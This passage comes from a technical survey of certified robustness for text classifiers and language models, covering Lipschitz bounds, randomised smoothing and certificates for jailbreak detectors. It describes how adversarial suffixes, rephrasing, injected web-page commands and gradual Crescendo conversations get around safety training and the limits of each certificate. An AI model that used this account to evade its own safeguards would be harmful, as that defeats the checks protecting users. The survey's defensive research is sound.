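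Such a certificate covers only the listed synonyms. Bouri and colleagues criticise defences based on randomised smoothing for often assuming that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. They instead train BERT with a penalty on bounds for the partial derivatives of attention. On IMDB film reviews, this raised accuracy under the TextFooler synonym attack from 10.3% to 85.3%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at about 92%. The 85.3% was measured under one attack on 1,000 reviews, so it isn't a certified accuracy.

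Ataei shows that, for a single attention head, a program can find the exact worst case over a list of token substitutions, even when the query also varies. Certification can therefore be easier for discrete text than for a continuous range of word vectors, although this result does not extend to a whole model.

### Lipschitz constants for edit distance

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method for building text classifiers that are 1-Lipschitz in the Levenshtein distance. LipsLev handles insertions and deletions, which change the length of the text and so rule out verifiers that need a fixed number of inputs.

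Inside the network, a text is a sequence of real vectors, and LipsLev measures the distance between two such sequences with the ERP distance. This is the smallest total over all ways of aligning the sequences, where replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length. For characters written as vectors with a single 1, a suitable choice of norm makes the ERP distance equal to the Levenshtein distance. Each layer has a constant that limits how much it can stretch the ERP distance, and the product rule applies as usual. The certified radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of the margin, rounded down to a whole number of edits.

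The classifiers read one character at a time and have a single convolutional layer. The exact figure in the table comes from testing every text within one edit of each input, which can be tens of thousands of variants. Each dataset's row shows the norm that certified the most texts at one edit.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Exact robust accuracy, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
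| AG-News, news topics | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2, film-review sentences | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News, 50 articles | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

On AG-News, computing a certificate took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive test. On held-out SST-2 sentences, the same kind of network reached 86% to 89% accuracy without the constraint and 63% to 67% with it.

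Certifying a transformer against character edits is difficult because of its tokeniser as well as its attention layers. The tokeniser groups characters into tokens before the network processes them, so one typing error can change several tokens, and nobody has a Lipschitz constant for that step. Transformers that take characters directly avoid the step but do poorly on some classification tasks. Existing local Lipschitz bounds for attention also assume ordinary norms, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider extending them to edit distance non-trivial.

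Randomised smoothing avoids these problems. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies the language model RoBERTa against insertions, deletions and substitutions by classifying thousands of copies of a text with random tokens deleted. If two texts differ in r replaced tokens, deleting each token with probability ψ removes all the differences with probability ψʳ. The remaining texts are then identical, so the classifier gives both the same answer. With ψ = 0.9, a unanimous vote for one class guarantees that class a majority after up to six replacements, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53.

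AdaptDel deletes a larger share of tokens from long texts because they can lose more and still be recognisable. Compared with earlier methods, it raised the average certified radius by more than 50% and lowered clean accuracy by at most two points. Huang and colleagues report much better accuracy and larger guarantees than LipsLev. They also call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning with a single word edit, and a faithful paraphrase can replace almost every word.

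### Certificates for chatbots and safety filters

SmoothLLM was the first defence to offer a formal certificate against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are jailbroken. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the certificate assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working once at least k of its characters change. Because this assumption is about the attack, an attacker can escape the guarantee by finding a suffix that still works after more changes.

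*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that an attack's success rate decays roughly exponentially as more characters change, so the assumption that it drops to zero after k changes rarely holds. The paper proposes a guarantee that allows some chance of success after k changes. This guarantee is more realistic, but its parameters still come from known attacks.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) drop assumptions about the attack and certify a simpler system, a language model that labels a prompt harmful or safe. They average its answers over noisy copies of the prompt. The guarantee covers any replacement of up to a given number of tokens.

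For 50 harmful requests, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens for a GPT-4o detector and 1.54 for a Llama-3-8B detector, when the noise replaced each token with a random one 10% of the time. Each certificate used a million noisy copies and holds with 99% confidence. These results depend on a very low threshold: the detector flags a prompt if its estimated chance of detecting harm in a noisy copy is above 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 22,000. When Chen and colleagues recalculated a set of the results with a threshold of 10%, the average radius fell to zero. They chose the low threshold using harmless prompts but did not independently measure how often the detector would flag such prompts in general use.

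A radius of two tokens is close to the largest desirable one for these prompts. If a request is harmful because of one verb and one object, replacing both makes it harmless, and a correct detector should change its answer. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens one could replace in each prompt before it could become harmless, and the average was 2.12. When the requests were repeated five times, the estimate rose to 14.6, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B reached at most about 7.

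Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, also guarantee robustness to a limited number of replaced tokens. Their method keeps the fixed instructions in a prompt intact, randomly removes parts of the user's text, and trains the model to cope with the gaps. On Llama-3, it cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% applies only to the attacks they ran, while the certificate covers every attack within the limit on replaced tokens but gives no guarantee beyond it.

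### Attacks that are not small changes

The best-known automated jailbreaks append about 20 tokens to a request. Chen and colleagues also tested a setting with padding after the request, where a Llama-3-8B detector had an average radius of 6.41 token replacements. These replacements can be anywhere in the original request or the padding, after a fixed opening of ten tokens. The guarantee excludes insertions, so it does not cover an added suffix of six tokens.

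A correct detector also could not ignore every suffix, because whether an added phrase is an attack depends on its meaning rather than its length. For example, adding "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous" can turn a harmful request into a reasonable one.

Rephrasing leaves a larger gap in what a certificate covers. An attacker can translate a request, present it as fiction or describe it without using any of its original words. The edit distance between the two versions may be as large as the length of the text. A radius large enough to cover the rephrased request would also cover unrelated harmless requests of similar length, and the model would have to treat them all alike.

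The problem is similar for instructions hidden in documents, such as a command on a web page for an AI assistant to forward the user's emails. The assistant's answer should change if a fact on the page changes, such as a price or date, but the assistant should ignore commands from the page's author. Adding a command can be a shorter edit than making a legitimate correction, so no distance based on the number or size of the edits can separate the two.

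Other attacks spread the request over a conversation. Crescendo, for example, starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden subject. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Crescendo succeeds almost every time against deployed models in fewer than ten turns.

### Long answers and conversations

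Suppose a model always picks the token with the highest score. If a perturbed prompt does not change the first token of the answer, the second step starts from the same generated text, and so on. Errors therefore do not build up, and the whole answer is certified up to the smallest radius at any step. But an answer of several hundred tokens usually contains steps where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. For a fixed Lipschitz bound, the radius is proportional to the gap between those scores, so a gap of 0.01 gives a radius 280 times smaller than a gap of 2.8.

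Most chatbots choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a guarantee has to limit how much those probabilities change. If a perturbation moves each score by at most 0.01, it multiplies the probability of any next token by at most e^0.02, or about 1.02. Over 500 tokens, the factor can reach e^10, or about 22,000. A harmful answer that originally had a one-in-a-million probability could then have a probability of about 2%.

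Liu and colleagues study the same effect over the turns of a conversation. If the model stays safe with a probability of at least 0.95 at every turn, the guaranteed probability that it stays safe throughout is the product of these bounds, which is about 0.60 for ten turns and 0.08 for fifty. They prove that this product is the exact probability for some systems, so better guarantees require further assumptions.

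Their main assumption, safety persistence, is that with probability at least β, the next state of the conversation is safe and keeps a fixed share of the current state's distance from the unsafe region. They conclude that the conversation stays safe for k turns with probability at least βᵏ. This would improve on the simple product of one-turn probabilities only if β were larger than the worst-case probability of staying safe for one turn. But under their definitions β can't be larger, because staying safe and keeping the distance is at most as likely as staying safe.

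Liu and colleagues also derive persistence from Lipschitz constants. This requires the combined effect of the altered message, the random variation in the reply and the normal drift of the conversation to be smaller than the distance to the unsafe region. They acknowledge that this condition often fails in practice, so their experiments estimate β by sampling. An estimate from sampled conversations does not cover the worst message an attacker could write. The formal guarantee also applies only to small edits, such as five changed characters per message. Under a Crescendo-style attack, the six models they tested stayed safe more often than the guarantee requires, but the guarantee does not cover that attack.

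### Stable answers and safe answers

A certificate can hold for a wrong answer, as with the cat labelled a dog in the first section. If a language model answers a harmful request, the certificate proves that it also answers every nearby version of the request.

Requiring identical text is also stricter than necessary. "I can't help with that" and "I won't help with that" are both refusals, but under a token-level certificate, changing one to the other counts as a failure. Certifying only the first few tokens is too weak, because a model can begin with a refusal and then comply.

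A detector avoids part of this problem because it gives one yes-or-no answer about the whole prompt, and the certificate covers that answer. Chen and colleagues state that the certificate does not guarantee the safety of the complete system, which also depends on the requests the detector misjudges from the start and on how the chatbot responds to those it lets through.

Models that act on a user's behalf need guarantees about consequences, for example that they never send private files to a stranger. To prove this with a Lipschitz bound, one would have to express the forbidden outcome as a function of the model's scores and show that it cannot occur in any permitted situation. The bound limits how fast the scores change, which is only part of that proof.

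### Where small perturbations are the real threat

Image inputs fit the theory much better. Pixels vary almost continuously, and changes too small for a person to notice can make commercial assistants misidentify people, as the first section described. A certified image encoder could limit how far such changes move the vectors that the language model receives. The language model would then need a bound only for changes within that limit.

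The available radii are still too small. Changing every colour value of a 224 × 224 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean perturbation of about 12.2, which is 86 times the common test radius of 36/255 and 12 times the larger ImageNet radius of 1. Such a guarantee also does not cover readable instructions written in the image, because the text changes many pixels by a large amount.

Certificates could also be used with probes, which are small classifiers, often linear, that read a model's internal activations to detect something such as deception or a harmful topic. A linear probe, like any linear classifier, is easy to certify exactly. Ataei's certificate can bound how much one attention head contributes to the probe's score when the head's inputs vary within a given region.

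This protects the probe against small errors in the activations, such as those from rounding or compressing the model, but an attacker who controls the prompt can move the activations much further. Protecting against that attacker requires a bound on how far the permitted changes to the text can move the activations, so one must again decide which changes to permit.

### Private training and low-precision arithmetic

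Lipschitz bounds also have uses unrelated to adversarial inputs. One is differentially private training, which adds noise to each weight update to hide whether a particular example was in the training data. The amount of noise depends on how much one example could change the update. Developers usually limit that change by clipping large gradients, but a network with a known bound on its gradients does not need clipping. Newhouse and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Béthune and others that trains Lipschitz networks privately without clipping.

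They also explain that this use is related to robustness because changing a weight in an early layer changes the input to all the later ones, so the effect on the output depends on the Lipschitz constant of the later layers. Private training with a loose bound would add far more noise than necessary, which makes this method impractical for the transformer with a bound of 10²⁶⁴. Newhouse and colleagues did not train any of their transformers privately.

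The same relationship limits the error from rounding weights to save memory, though the measured activations may matter more here than the bound. The largest activation in Newhouse and colleagues' best large model is 160, which fits within a common 8-bit number format that holds values up to 448. The baseline's activations would need rescaling. Newhouse and colleagues leave low-precision inference to future work.
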